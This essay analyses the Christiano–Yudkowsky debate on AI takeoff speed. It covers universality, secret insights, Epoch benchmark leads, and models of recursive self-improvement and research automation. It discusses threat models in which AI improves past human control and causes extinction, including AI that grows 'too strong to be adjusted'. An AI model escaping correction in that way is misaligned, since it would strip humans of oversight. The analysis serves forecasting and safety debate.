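Given enough time, humans can learn new subjects, invent tools for thinking and design machines that think better than they do, whereas a chess program left running for a thousand years would only play more chess. Christiano calls the point that divides these two kinds of system a universality threshold. In the argument for fast takeoff, early AI is like a handicapped human whose handicap slowly shrinks. On this view, AI is below the threshold today and will be above it once the handicap is gone, so it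 must cross the threshold at some moment in between, and it takes off then.

Christiano objects that the first universal systems should appear early and be weak in other respects. Developers will be trying to make early AI as useful as possible, so if universality is incredibly helpful, they will give up speed or low cost to get it. Universality would come late only if it needed some secret ingredient, which he has already argued is unlikely. He also says that people could probably build a universal AI already, but don't because it would be really slow and universality isn't yet important to performance. He doesn't defend this claim, saying the argument would be too complicated to make in the essay, and he doesn't rest his case on it.

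Yudkowsky thinks the main claim, that the first universal AI will be weaker than the first humans were, is "very plausibly true", but he denies that it comes close to establishing Christiano's conclusion. For a slow takeoff, developers must find a kind of AI that is general enough to double the world economy in four years but can't be scaled up enough to end the world. They must also find it at least four years before anyone finds a kind that can. Christiano argues only that universality starts out weak, and doesn't say how long it stays weak after someone gives the system a hundred times more computing power.

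Yudkowsky also doubts that such a system would be weak in the ways that matter. Early humans couldn't write software, do exact arithmetic, inspect their own memories or become superhuman at Go after a day of playing against themselves. A newly universal AI might be able to do all of these from the start, because its developers could connect it to skills that other networks had already learned from enormous datasets.

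How quickly a weak universal AI grows strong depends partly on what share of the available computing power its developers used to build it. If they used nearly all of it and the supply grows fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase in computing power takes a little over three years. If they built it as a side project on 1 percent of their machines, they can make that increase immediately. Christiano's reasoning supports the first case, because developers who value universality will spend heavily to get it. But his remark that people could build a slow universal AI today but don't bother to seems closer to the second.

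The fourth argument is that understanding might "click" because everything in the world is connected to everything else, so a learner might go from understanding very little to nearly everything. Christiano writes that he does not yet understand this argument and isn't sure it has any merit. One reader, struck by this, commented, "I am very much a person of the click."

Yudkowsky says Christiano has misstated the idea, which is about a mechanism for learning rather than how the things a learner knows fit together. He again points to human origins, where brains selected for making handaxes could later work out how to build spaceships. In his version, the same machinery turns out to work on subjects it was never selected for, without anything having to click for a particular person.

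Yudkowsky thought in 2021 that gradient descent had not produced machinery of this kind, because the networks it trained did poorly outside the areas their data covered. He conceded that there might be an intermediate kind of AI, more general than this but less general than humans, but nobody had seen one. He remarked in passing that GPT-3 could look like a click, because it gained many abilities at once that GPT-2 lacked.

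### A world without secrets

On the afternoon of 15 September 2021, after the debate, Yudkowsky generalized his objection to the economic argument, using an idea from the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel uses "secrets" to mean things people could find out but that are not yet widely known. He thinks people innovate only if they believe such secrets exist, and that innovation in rich countries slowed partly because people stopped believing in them.

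According to Yudkowsky, Christiano assumes that no important secrets about AI will remain by the time anyone is seriously building AGI. In such a world, nobody could spend $1 billion on computing power for the path that leads to AGI before others had spent $100 million on it. Many powerful companies and governments would have to know which path was right and how profitable it would be, and act on that knowledge as early as they could.

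Yudkowsky had written fiction about a world like this, dath ilan. When a pandemic starts there, mRNA vaccine factories already exist, because investors calculated long before that fast vaccines would be valuable. The real world had no such factories ready for Covid-19. He concludes that real investors also miss profitable routes in technology, and that a good part of technological progress happens before people agree on which designs will be profitable.

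Yudkowsky didn't claim to know that AGI would be a secret. He thought the first path to it might extend work that earlier investors had already found profitable and that dozens of competitors were pursuing. He could also imagine, a little less easily, that it would come from the most heavily pursued approach. But he argued that competition on a known approach doesn't necessarily keep everyone level. He pointed to the chip industry, where TSMC had an advantage that its rivals didn't share, as Intel had before it. He had also asked Christiano how Nvidia could charge about ten times what its chips cost to make if leads were so hard to keep. Christiano answered that Nvidia had historically sold few chips outside gaming, so its lead hadn't been valuable enough for others to challenge.

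A commenter under the transcript thought Yudkowsky had made Christiano's position more extreme than it was. The commenter argued that slow takeoff rules out only a single giant secret that would make both 30 percent annual growth and structures around the sun possible. It allows any number of medium-sized secrets, each worth perhaps $1 billion, that different companies discover at different times. The commenter suggested asking how "lumpy" progress will be.

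If AI had to become a million times more effective at some task, developers could get there through a thousand improvements of 1.4 percent each, twenty doublings, or two thousandfold leaps. The first path resembles the steady manufacturing industry that Yudkowsky accuses Christiano of having in mind. If the twenty doublings came six months apart, each would surprise people and might briefly put its discoverer ahead, but the whole process would still take ten years. Of the three paths, only the two leaps would let a developer gain a decisive advantage by keeping an insight secret.

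This is a better way to state the disagreement, as long as most secrets are valuable on their own. If several medium-sized secrets are useless until somebody has all of them, finding the last one has the same effect as finding a giant one.

### What reasoning models changed

Training models to reason is the most important new technique in AI since the debate, and it provides some evidence about lumpiness. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers train such models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and the models work through a problem at length before they reply.

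Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes one way to measure the effect in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The index is a single scale that draws on nearly 40 benchmarks. A benchmark stops being informative once models can answer almost everything in it, so Epoch combines easy and hard ones to compare models that are years apart. It fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150.

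Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, in a nearly straight line, while the best models without reasoning had gained about 6 points a year. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was already nearly 5 points above the older one, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate. If the older trend had continued, the best AI would score about 146 in November 2026, a level OpenAI's o3 passed in April 2025.

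The individual records show the same pattern. OpenAI's o1-mini beat the previous best score by 6.6 points, and o1 beat o1-mini by 6.0 points three months later. None of the next eleven records, up to June 2026, beat the one before it by more than 3.2 points.

Reasoning may not have caused all of this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives April 2024 as the best-fit date for the acceleration, five months before the first reasoning models, and describes the two as only roughly coinciding. METR, an evaluation group, measures the length of task that AI can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes people. Progress on that measure sped up by 40 percent in October 2024, compared with 90 percent for the index. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looks for a break in four measures and finds one in the index and in some of the others. It also counts nearly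 every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the faster trend includes the effect of anything else that changed after that date.

If reasoning was responsible for much of the gain, it is a good example of a medium-sized secret. It produced a visible jump followed by faster progress, which is less gradual than a thousand small improvements would be. But it didn't turn a weak AI into an overwhelmingly powerful one, and other laboratories had similar models within months.

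### How long a lead lasts

Epoch's scores and release dates also show how long a laboratory stayed ahead after setting a record. The table lists seven record-holding models and, for each, the first model from another laboratory to beat its score.

| Record-holder | Released | First rival to beat its score | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 |
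| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |

The longest of these leads was about seven months. The margin of error is often 2 or 3 points either way, so some of the scores are too close for the exact number of days to mean much. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts 12 times since March 2023 that the record passed from one laboratory to another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held every record in Epoch's September 2026 analysis.

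The gap was even shorter in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, and two days later Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave it a record score of 174, against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's trend line had pointed to about 168 for that week, with 174 at the top of the expected range, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend. By the 17th, Epoch rated OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried both and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee.

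Small differences on the index call for some caution, because Epoch's figures for the same model change slightly between publications. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 rather than 169. He also shows that an overall score can hide a rival's lead in one field. GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, and set a record in mathematics, but it trailed in software engineering by 164 to 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, report a similar result for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. It came first on their 206 professional tasks, in fields from chip design to law, but they call it bad at software engineering.

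On the public evidence, Christiano has been right about leads among the top laboratories. In the three years after GPT-4, no laboratory pulled away from the rest. They are all spending heavily on much the same approach, and when one finds an improvement, the others match it within weeks or months. A lead of that length could still matter if AI were improving much faster than it is now.

The data are much weaker evidence about whether somebody will find a decisive insight later. There were thirteen new records between September 2024 and June 2026. If each had carried an independent one-in-five chance of a decisive leap, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of seeing none, so the data count against leaps that common. If the chance had been one in twenty, a run without any would happen about half the time. And if Yudkowsky is right about what follows a decisive leap, the graph could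 never include one, because nobody would survive to add it.

Laboratories would also score nearly the same if they were all following the same recipe and missing the same idea. That idea would affect the index only once it raised scores on the benchmarks Epoch uses, and Yudkowsky had acknowledged that the decisive technology might first prove powerful elsewhere. He expected it to appear as a prototype inside a laboratory, where it would normally have no public score until its makers released it.

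## Self-improvement and the point where AI overtakes human researchers

A laboratory could also get far ahead without a decisive insight if its AI became good enough at AI research to build a better AI, which then built an even better one, a process called recursive self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 description of this process. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so he expected an "intelligence explosion".

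Christiano also expects runaway growth, and his essay disputes only its timing. He writes that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. The mediocre AI would already speed up research a little, and people would see the acceleration coming.

"Oh, come on," Yudkowsky replied. He said that even simple models of self-improvement don't work like that, and gave an example from nuclear physics.

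### Two nearly identical piles

In a nuclear pile, the multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Yudkowsky compared a pile with a factor of 0.999 to one with a factor of 1.001. A disturbance of size 1 shrinks with each generation of fissions in the first pile and grows in the second.

| Generations | Factor 0.999 | Factor 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
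| 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 22,000 |

In the weaker pile, one extra fission leads to a total of 1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … = 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000 fissions before the disturbance dies out. In the other pile, whose factor is only 0.2 percent higher, the disturbance keeps growing until something intervenes.

Yudkowsky concludes that Christiano could be right that AI mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it, and still nobody would get any warning. He thinks Christiano's readers will take "before" to mean five years before, but it could just as well mean five days. He notes that people took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time in evolution. He says the equivalent for AI would be mediocre AI arriving a month before great AI, or possibly an hour.

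That translation depends on whether one measures time against natural selection or human generations. Ten thousand years is short for natural selection, but it is about 400 human generations, and humans were making the improvements. If people are still doing most of the work when AI becomes mediocre at research, the human timescale seems the better guide.

Yudkowsky had told the story of the first nuclear pile at length in 2008, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. Enrico Fermi calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers. After adding the 57th, his team pulled the last control rod out in steps. The radiation rose and leveled off after each step until the last, when it kept rising. The neutron multiplication factor was then 1.0006. The radiation doubled every two minutes, and Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

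At that factor, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. The reaction grew some 16,000-fold, and Fermi still had time to stop it. The story supports Yudkowsky's claim that a small step can change everything, but the reaction grew slowly enough to control because the factor was barely above 1 and Fermi raised it carefully.

Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact in 2008, because a nuclear pile repeats the same reaction, whereas a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice.

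### Fuel, neutrons and the length of a generation

A commenter under the 2021 transcript objected that the nuclear pile analogy merges two quantities. The uranium determines a pile's multiplication factor, but the number of neutrons is what grows explosively, and extra neutrons don't add uranium. In the simplest models of self-improvement, a single quantity, intelligence, produces more of itself. The commenter thought fire might be a better comparison, because a fire produces the heat that keeps it going.

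A fire still has a threshold, since it goes out if it loses heat faster than it makes it. But an AI doesn't lose ability when research goes badly. Poor returns would slow its improvement without reversing it. Ord gives the usual equation for a model with one quantity, where *A* is the AI's capability:

rate of improvement = *k* × *A*^*r*

The equation has no threshold value of *A* at which self-improvement begins. The exponent *r* determines how the pace changes. If *r* is 1, every doubling of *A* takes the same amount of time. If *r* is higher, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and *A* becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity; the equation stops describing reality before then.

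| Exponent *r* | Each doubling takes | Time until the model reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | as long as the last | never |
| 1.1 | 93% as long | 15 years |
| 1.5 | 71% as long | 3.4 years |
| 2 | half as long | 2 years |

Part of Yudkowsky's point still holds, because the outcome is very sensitive to a number that nobody can measure well. But in this model an explosion builds up from the start, without the sudden change that a nuclear pile goes through when its neutron multiplication factor reaches 1.

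New chips and human ideas might act on AI research as added uranium acts on a nuclear pile, by raising the number of further improvements each improvement leads to. The speed of a takeoff would then depend on how fast that number rises and how long a generation lasts, meaning the time from one improvement to those it leads to. If the number has just reached 1 and rises by 0.02 a year, generations of a month produce growth of only about 13 percent in the first year, while generations of an hour produce more than 200-fold growth within three months.

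A generation of AI improvement can take anywhere from seconds to decades. Ord's examples of feedback loops include developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines, which takes decades; designing a better way to train a large model, which takes months; and rewriting the software around a model, which takes seconds. The fast loops would support Yudkowsky's argument, but Ord expects them to run out of gains quickly if nothing else about the AI changes.

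### When AI is as useful as the researchers

Christiano argued this more fully in the live discussion than in the essay. He expects AI in any given field to become steadily more useful until it contributes as much as people do, and to overtake them at about that point because its contribution is growing faster. Until then, people do most of the work of improving AI, so at the crossover it is still improving at roughly the pace people can manage. He therefore guessed that AI's usefulness would take about a year to double at that point, rather than a few weeks.

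For example, suppose people contribute 1 unit of research a year and AI's contribution doubles annually.

| Years from crossover | AI's contribution | Humans and AI together |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 |

Three years before AI overtakes human researchers, it has already made research 12.5 percent faster. Christiano asked why AI would overtake people only when it could double its ability in ten seconds rather than a year. He compared this to predicting that cultural evolution would be infinitely fast, when he thought the obvious prediction was that it would overtake biological evolution once it was as fast. Yudkowsky asked when in human prehistory cultural evolution was supposed to have overtaken biological evolution in this way.

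If AI's contribution to research grows continuously from less than the human contribution to more, the two must be equal at some point. The weak step is inferring that AI's contribution will be growing slowly then. People might improve an AI's underlying ability at their usual pace while its usefulness rises sharply, as in the twenty-step task. If research is like that task, one new model could take AI from a minor help to the main contributor.

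Yudkowsky had suggested another reason the crossover would be short. Once developers have a working artificial brain, they can make it a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many chips, and it can run some thoughts 10,000 times as fast. It could then have more brainpower than the people who designed it. A company that already used most of its chips for training can't easily build the larger brain, but it can use those chips to run many copies of the one it has.

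### Six months, then three

In Christiano's account, at some point after the crossover AI makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast. The next doubling may take another six months, the one after that three months, "and then...". If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the one before, the total is 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months.

| Speed of research | How long this lasts | Progress made, in years at the old speed |
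|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6 months | 1 |
| 4× | 3 months | 1 |
| 8× | 6 weeks | 1 |
| 16× | 3 weeks | 1 |

In the last column, each doubling requires the same amount of research, one year's worth at the old speed. This assumes that improvements never get harder to find. If each doubling required one and a half times as much research as the last, the series would take two years instead of one. If each required twice as much, every doubling would take six months instead of being shorter than the last.

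The time it takes to produce a new model also limits how short the doublings can get. If it always takes at least a month, the doublings stop getting shorter once research is running at 16 times its old speed. Ord thinks some limit of this kind is likely. It rules out the vertical curve, but research could still speed up extremely fast. If its speed doubles every month, it becomes about 4,000 times faster in a year.

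One year is far too short for Christiano's doubling test, so the slow part of his takeoff has to come before AI doubles the speed of research. In 2022 he predicted that by then similar AI systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, with a median guess of about $1 trillion. That is only about 1 percent of world output, so if the six-and-three-month sequence began at that point, the economy wouldn't have time for a four-year doubling first. Christiano seems to have seen this problem, because in the same discussion he said there was a reasonable chance that takeoff would fail his test, though he gave a very low probability to one that takes weeks or comes from a small team.

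### What "twice as fast" means

Yudkowsky doubted that Christiano's prediction had a definite meaning. He asked whether it would come true if a narrow AI program helped design a chip, and researchers using that chip wrote a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said no, because the entire field has to move twice as fast. Yudkowsky asked whether this included the journal editors. Christiano explained that he meant the field's overall output, including the effect of whatever bottlenecks exist in practice.

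Yudkowsky and Christiano then argued about whether anyone can measure that output. Yudkowsky felt that AI had progressed faster from 2015 to 2017 than from 2018 to 2020, but he couldn't say what had been faster, and he asked what the vertical axis of such a graph would be. Christiano offered two measures that he predicted Yudkowsky wouldn't like. The first is how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, and the second is how quickly results or revenue in a given field increase when spending stays the same. Yudkowsky thought the first would be "cool to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important.

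Five years later the problem is still unsolved. Ord notes that researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence, and that even if they agreed on how to rank AI systems, they would have to decide how far apart the ranks are. Chess programs, for example, have improved their Elo ratings at a roughly steady rate. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

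Christiano's prediction can partly avoid this difficulty because it is about how long progress takes. If people with AI achieve in six months what people alone would have achieved in twelve, research is twice as fast on any scale that ranks the systems in the same order. But nobody can observe how long people alone would have taken.

Bottlenecks are a more serious objection. If AI does half of the work in research ten times as fast and people do the other half at their old pace, research as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't make it more than twice as fast. If AI does 90 percent of the work ten times as fast, research goes 5.3 times as fast. Yudkowsky pointed out that a human gatekeeper could therefore make it impossible for Christiano's prediction to come true, and asked whether that meant no explosion could happen. Christiano answered that in that case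 "I will have been wrong".

### Unused AI and the last human

As an important exception, Christiano thought a hard takeoff very likely if people are at first unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day start. In the crossover example, four years after AI draws level with people, it could contribute 16 units of research to their 1. If it had contributed nothing until then, research would become 17 times faster on the day it started.

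This brings him closer to Yudkowsky, who expects a "weird powerful prototype" that nobody has used to automate much research, because earlier versions weren't useful for research or large companies were slow to adopt them. It also complicates safety policy. Ord suggests that laws or company rules might restrict self-improvement, for instance by pausing it at certain levels of capability. By Christiano's reasoning, a rule that keeps AI out of research while AI continues to improve could cause a jump when the rule ends. Lifting the rule in stages would reduce the danger.

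The essay's section on full automation addresses a related argument, that output might jump when the last person leaves a process. Christiano expects that person to have been improving the output modestly rather than acting as a bottleneck. Yudkowsky calls this a poor description of how cars replaced horses or how people stopped being useful at Go.

Christiano's answer works only if AI can already do the remaining person's job almost as well, since a company will then stop waiting for that person as soon as the delay costs more than the AI's mistakes. If AI can't do the job at all, the person is a bottleneck. Suppose people do the last 10 percent of the work and AI does the rest a hundred times faster than they used to. The whole process is then about nine times faster than it was without AI. When AI learns to do the last part equally fast, the process becomes a hundred times faster than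 it was without AI, which is an elevenfold jump from the previous stage.

### Davidson's model and its successors

Davidson made the main later attempt to quantify this in a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He estimated the time between AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

Davidson first estimated how much more "effective compute" it takes to train the more capable AI. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so an algorithm that needs half as many calculations for the same result counts as doubling the compute. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible. He then simulated how quickly more spending and better chips and algorithms would close this gap.

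His best-guess run took about 12 years with human effort alone, and about 5 when he let AI automate part of the research and the wider economy as it improved. Across many runs with varied assumptions, the median was about 3 years, with a 10 percent chance of less than 10 months and a 10 percent chance of more than 12 years. He thought AI would then take less than a year to go from matching people at essentially all cognitive tasks to far surpassing them.

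On Davidson's numbers, help from AI more than halves the length of a takeoff but doesn't reduce it to days. This is close to Christiano's view. Alexander, in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, compares such a takeoff to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down.

The model can't settle the argument with Yudkowsky because it assumes that AI improves continuously with research effort. Davidson widened his final estimates by eye to allow for jumps, among other things. The model produces faster takeoffs when AGI is easier to build, partly because developers can then cross the gap quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips for a single training run. Its median date for AGI was 2043. If AGI comes much sooner, the model implies that three years is probably too long an estimate for takeoff.

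No one model has clearly replaced Davidson's. Newer work concentrates on the feedback loop itself, including papers that Davidson wrote with Daniel Eth in 2025 and with others in 2026. Ord explains the approach, which adapts an economic theory of how research produces new ideas:

rate of improvement = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

*A* is now the efficiency of AI software, *L* is the amount of research labor, and *δ* is a constant for how productive researchers are. *λ* measures how much extra researchers help, and is at most 1 because they partly duplicate one another's work. *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does the research, *L* is the number of chips multiplied by *A*, because more efficient software lets the same chips do more work. With a fixed number of chips, the rate of improvement is then proportional to *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*).

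Progress accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*. With *λ* at 0.7 and *β* at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 87 percent as long as the last. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last, and progress slows. Christiano's halving sequence is an extreme case, because it requires *β* to be zero.

Ord cautions that these models describe an explosion in efficiency and leave out gains in intelligence, so the real process could be faster. They also treat the feedback as continuous, although each round of improvement takes time. When Ord includes that time, growth can head toward infinity only if the length of each round shrinks toward zero quickly enough, however large the gain from each one. He finds it more plausible that growth accelerates from a human pace to a much faster machine pace, stays there for a while and then levels off.

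### How much AI speeds up AI research now

In August 2026, Ord still described the existing cases of AI helping to build AI as minor examples of partial automation. These included AI that found better training methods and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, AI that writes code for new AI systems, and AI that runs experiments to improve them.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much faster research is going. If writing code takes 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI does all of it instantly, research becomes 1.7 times as fast. But if the researcher spends the saved hours checking the code, research is no faster, even though AI wrote all of it.

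People are also bad at judging how AI affects their own work. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterward believed it had saved 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it. METR tried to repeat the trial later in 2025, but many developers were no longer willing to do some of their tasks without AI, which made the comparison unreliable. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by then.

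The 2025 result is now a poor guide to the size of the effect because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026. The gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is more likely to have lasted. That gap is a reason to be cautious about surveys such as Anthropic's from August 2025, in which 132 of its engineers and researchers said on average that Claude made them about 50 percent more productive. Even if they were right, progress also depends on other inputs, such as computing power for experiments, which doesn't increase when engineers become more productive.

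Forecasters who expect very fast progress make the same distinction. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, AI speeds up the leading company's progress on algorithms by 50 percent in early 2026. By March 2027 in the scenario, the company is running 200,000 copies of an AI that outperforms its best programmers, but progress is only about four times as fast as it would be without AI, because other parts of research limit the pace.

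Epoch's index is an indirect check on actual progress. Its record scores have stayed fairly close to a straight line since September 2024, though Fable 5.2 was somewhat above it. If research had doubled in speed and then doubled again six months later, the line should have curved sharply upward, unless each point on the index had also become much harder to gain. So the public scores show no sign of the later stages of Christiano's sequence, but they can't rule out the first. Companies were also spending more on chips and researchers every year, and the scores don't show how much of the progress came from AI.

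Records of past growth can't show whether an explosion will follow because, as Ord points out, that depends on the returns to research at levels of ability that nobody has reached. He proposes that governments require the leading laboratories to report how long each generation of AI takes them to develop, especially the two main stages of training. If AI is beginning to take over their research, those times should get shorter.

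## What each side conceded or reframed

This table covers the essay's thirteen headings in order. The last column gives Christiano's position by the end of 2021, after the live debate and the conversations that followed it.

| Claim in the essay | Yudkowsky's objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff means AI changes the world sooner | The date of superintelligence depends on how intelligence scales, so nobody can hold it fixed | Kept |
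| World output doubles over four years before it doubles in one | Output stays on trend until AI can bypass the economy | Narrowed: Christiano would distrust the forecast if AI took off as early as 2025 |
| A slightly worse AI comes first, with almost as much effect | Similar technology can have very different effects | Restated: earlier systems can do practically the same thing, more slowly |
| Chimpanzees are weak evidence, because evolution wasn't making them useful | Small changes to a design can still add enormous ability | Kept |
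| People will see AGI coming and invest heavily | The decisive system may be a prototype far from the main investment | Kept, and made more specific |
| A single decisive insight is unlikely | Flight, fission, Go and protein folding all had surprising leaps | Narrowed to fields where people already spend heavily |
| Universal AI will appear early and weak | Plausible, but it may not stay weak for long | Kept |
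| There may be nothing in the idea of sudden understanding | The idea concerns a mechanism for learning | Dropped as a separate topic |
| Delays in deploying AI shrink gradually | Laws and bureaucracy cause most of the delay | Narrowed to chips, factories and similar industries |
| AI that is mediocre at self-improvement comes before AI that is great at it | "Before" could mean five days | Restated as a crossover between human and AI research |
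| Half the money would have bought a very profitable AI six months earlier | This assumes that people can control the AI and that there are no thresholds | Restated: research rarely produces something worth far more than it cost |
| The last person to leave a process was not a bottleneck | Irrelevant, and a poor description of horses and Go | Narrowed: a jump is likely if people leave capable AI unused |
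| Each argument for fast takeoff is consistent with continuous change | An essay that assumed fast takeoff could say the same in reverse | Restated as a claim about how most technologies develop |

Most of these changes happened because Christiano had to say more precisely what he meant. He kept his conclusion, but the debate changed his idea of what Yudkowsky believed.

### Why earnings stopped being a test

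Christiano said his "main update" from the conversation was understanding that Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a model that earned vast sums, even if they could do so with one that ended the world. Regulation, opposition to building and general sluggishness would prevent the earnings. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that the model that ends the world would also be the first to cross some threshold, such as reaching the core of generality.

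Christiano had hoped to test their views by watching for products that suddenly earned a fortune, since anyone can check a company's revenue. But if AI revenue rises smoothly for five years, that won't show which of them is right, because both men expect it, for different reasons.

Money had also been Christiano's only general way to judge whether a development was important. Without it, every surprising result would lead to another argument about how much it mattered and how hard anyone had been trying. He called Yudkowsky's thresholds "bonkers" and said he would love to bet against them, but he saw few differences in what the two views predicted in advance.

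Lightly regulated products might still have worked as a test. Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose something like Codex, OpenAI's 2021 model for writing code. But both men saw problems with this too. Competition could keep prices and revenue low even if users gained a lot, and programmers might be slow to adopt even a much better model. The size of each step would also depend on when the company chose to release a new version.

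Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to regulation on 21 September, in a transcribed conversation with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra pointed out that Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its AI chips, and that no regulator had stopped it. She expected large gains in industries that rarely deal with the public, such as manufacturing, shipping and chip design. Christiano added that housing and healthcare, Yudkowsky's usual examples, weren't central to anyone's account of how explosive growth begins.

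Yudkowsky conceded that if AI could speed up the whole process of making chips, with no other bottlenecks, that would matter more to runaway self-improvement than he usually assumed. He imagined an industry that made up 2.5 percent of world output and then quadrupled. This alone would raise world output by only 7.5 percent, so a boom that both men considered important could leave the economy far short of a four-year doubling. Christiano said he was more interested in how quickly AI software could improve itself, and how much people would spend to start that process, than in whether this whole industry would grow explosively.

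### What Yudkowsky conceded

Christiano opened the live debate by saying that any predictions about 2015 to 2020 one could draw from Yudkowsky's views were "much more wrong than right". Yudkowsky agreed that he had been wrong, but in the opposite direction from what Christiano meant. He thought progress in those years had been even more abrupt than he had predicted, and further from Hanson's view than his own was. In November he said that arguing with Hanson had made him "much too conservative" about how soon AI would come and how early it would generalize. He was admitting a forecasting error, but not one that supports the gradualists.

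Yudkowsky conceded more when he allowed that AGI might come from a field where many developers were already competing and making money. Christiano's economic argument depends on this premise. Yudkowsky accepted it as possible but denied that it would make the outcome safe or gradual, and he expected "weird, discontinuous, and fatal behaviors" even in such a world.

Yudkowsky's third concession was about Christiano himself. In the log, Yudkowsky had written that the essay took in the same sort of people who had believed Hanson in 2008 and were then caught out by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. Christiano replied in the comments that he found this frustrating and condescending, and that GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky acknowledged the frustration and placed Christiano in "a distinct and more clueful class" than the early effective altruists who had agreed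 with Hanson, but he didn't withdraw his claim that the essay repeats Hanson's mistakes.

Yudkowsky also told Cotra that there might be a strange period, lasting two years or three months, with "half-genius systems running around", though he didn't think anyone would let them build houses. Two years of such systems would still be much closer to Christiano's picture than business as usual until the last day would be.

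### "Everyone still dies"

Twice in the log, Yudkowsky describes how weaker AI might make money or double the economy first, then answers, "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." He means that an economic boom matters only if it helps people survive what comes after.

One commenter called Yudkowsky's reply a "bucket error", meaning that he was treating two separate questions as one. The essay is about how fast AI will progress, and Christiano never claimed that a slow takeoff would prevent human extinction.

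The objection is correct as far as the essay's thesis goes. Christiano told Yudkowsky and Cotra that the difficulty of aligning AI was almost entirely independent of takeoff speed, though a fast takeoff would make early preparation more useful. But in the same conversation, Yudkowsky traced much of the danger to AI that "hits harder, faster, gets too strong to be adjusted". If he is right, a slower takeoff should help at least a little, because people would have longer to make adjustments. His "so what" therefore depends on his separate belief that people would waste the extra time, as he thought they had with Covid.

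### Credit for past surprises

Christiano didn't mind if their disagreement had no observable consequences before the end. But in that case, he said, Yudkowsky shouldn't claim great predictions for his own view or bad ones for the opposing view, because anyone who wants credit for a surprise has to make a prediction in advance.

Yudkowsky applied the same rule to Christiano, saying it wasn't enough to call GPT-3 unsurprising afterward. He gave some credit to Dario Amodei, a former research leader at OpenAI who now runs Anthropic, for clearly predicting it. He also asked whether Christiano had said publicly, before AlphaGo's victories, that it would win because it was on trend, and Christiano went to search his old comments.

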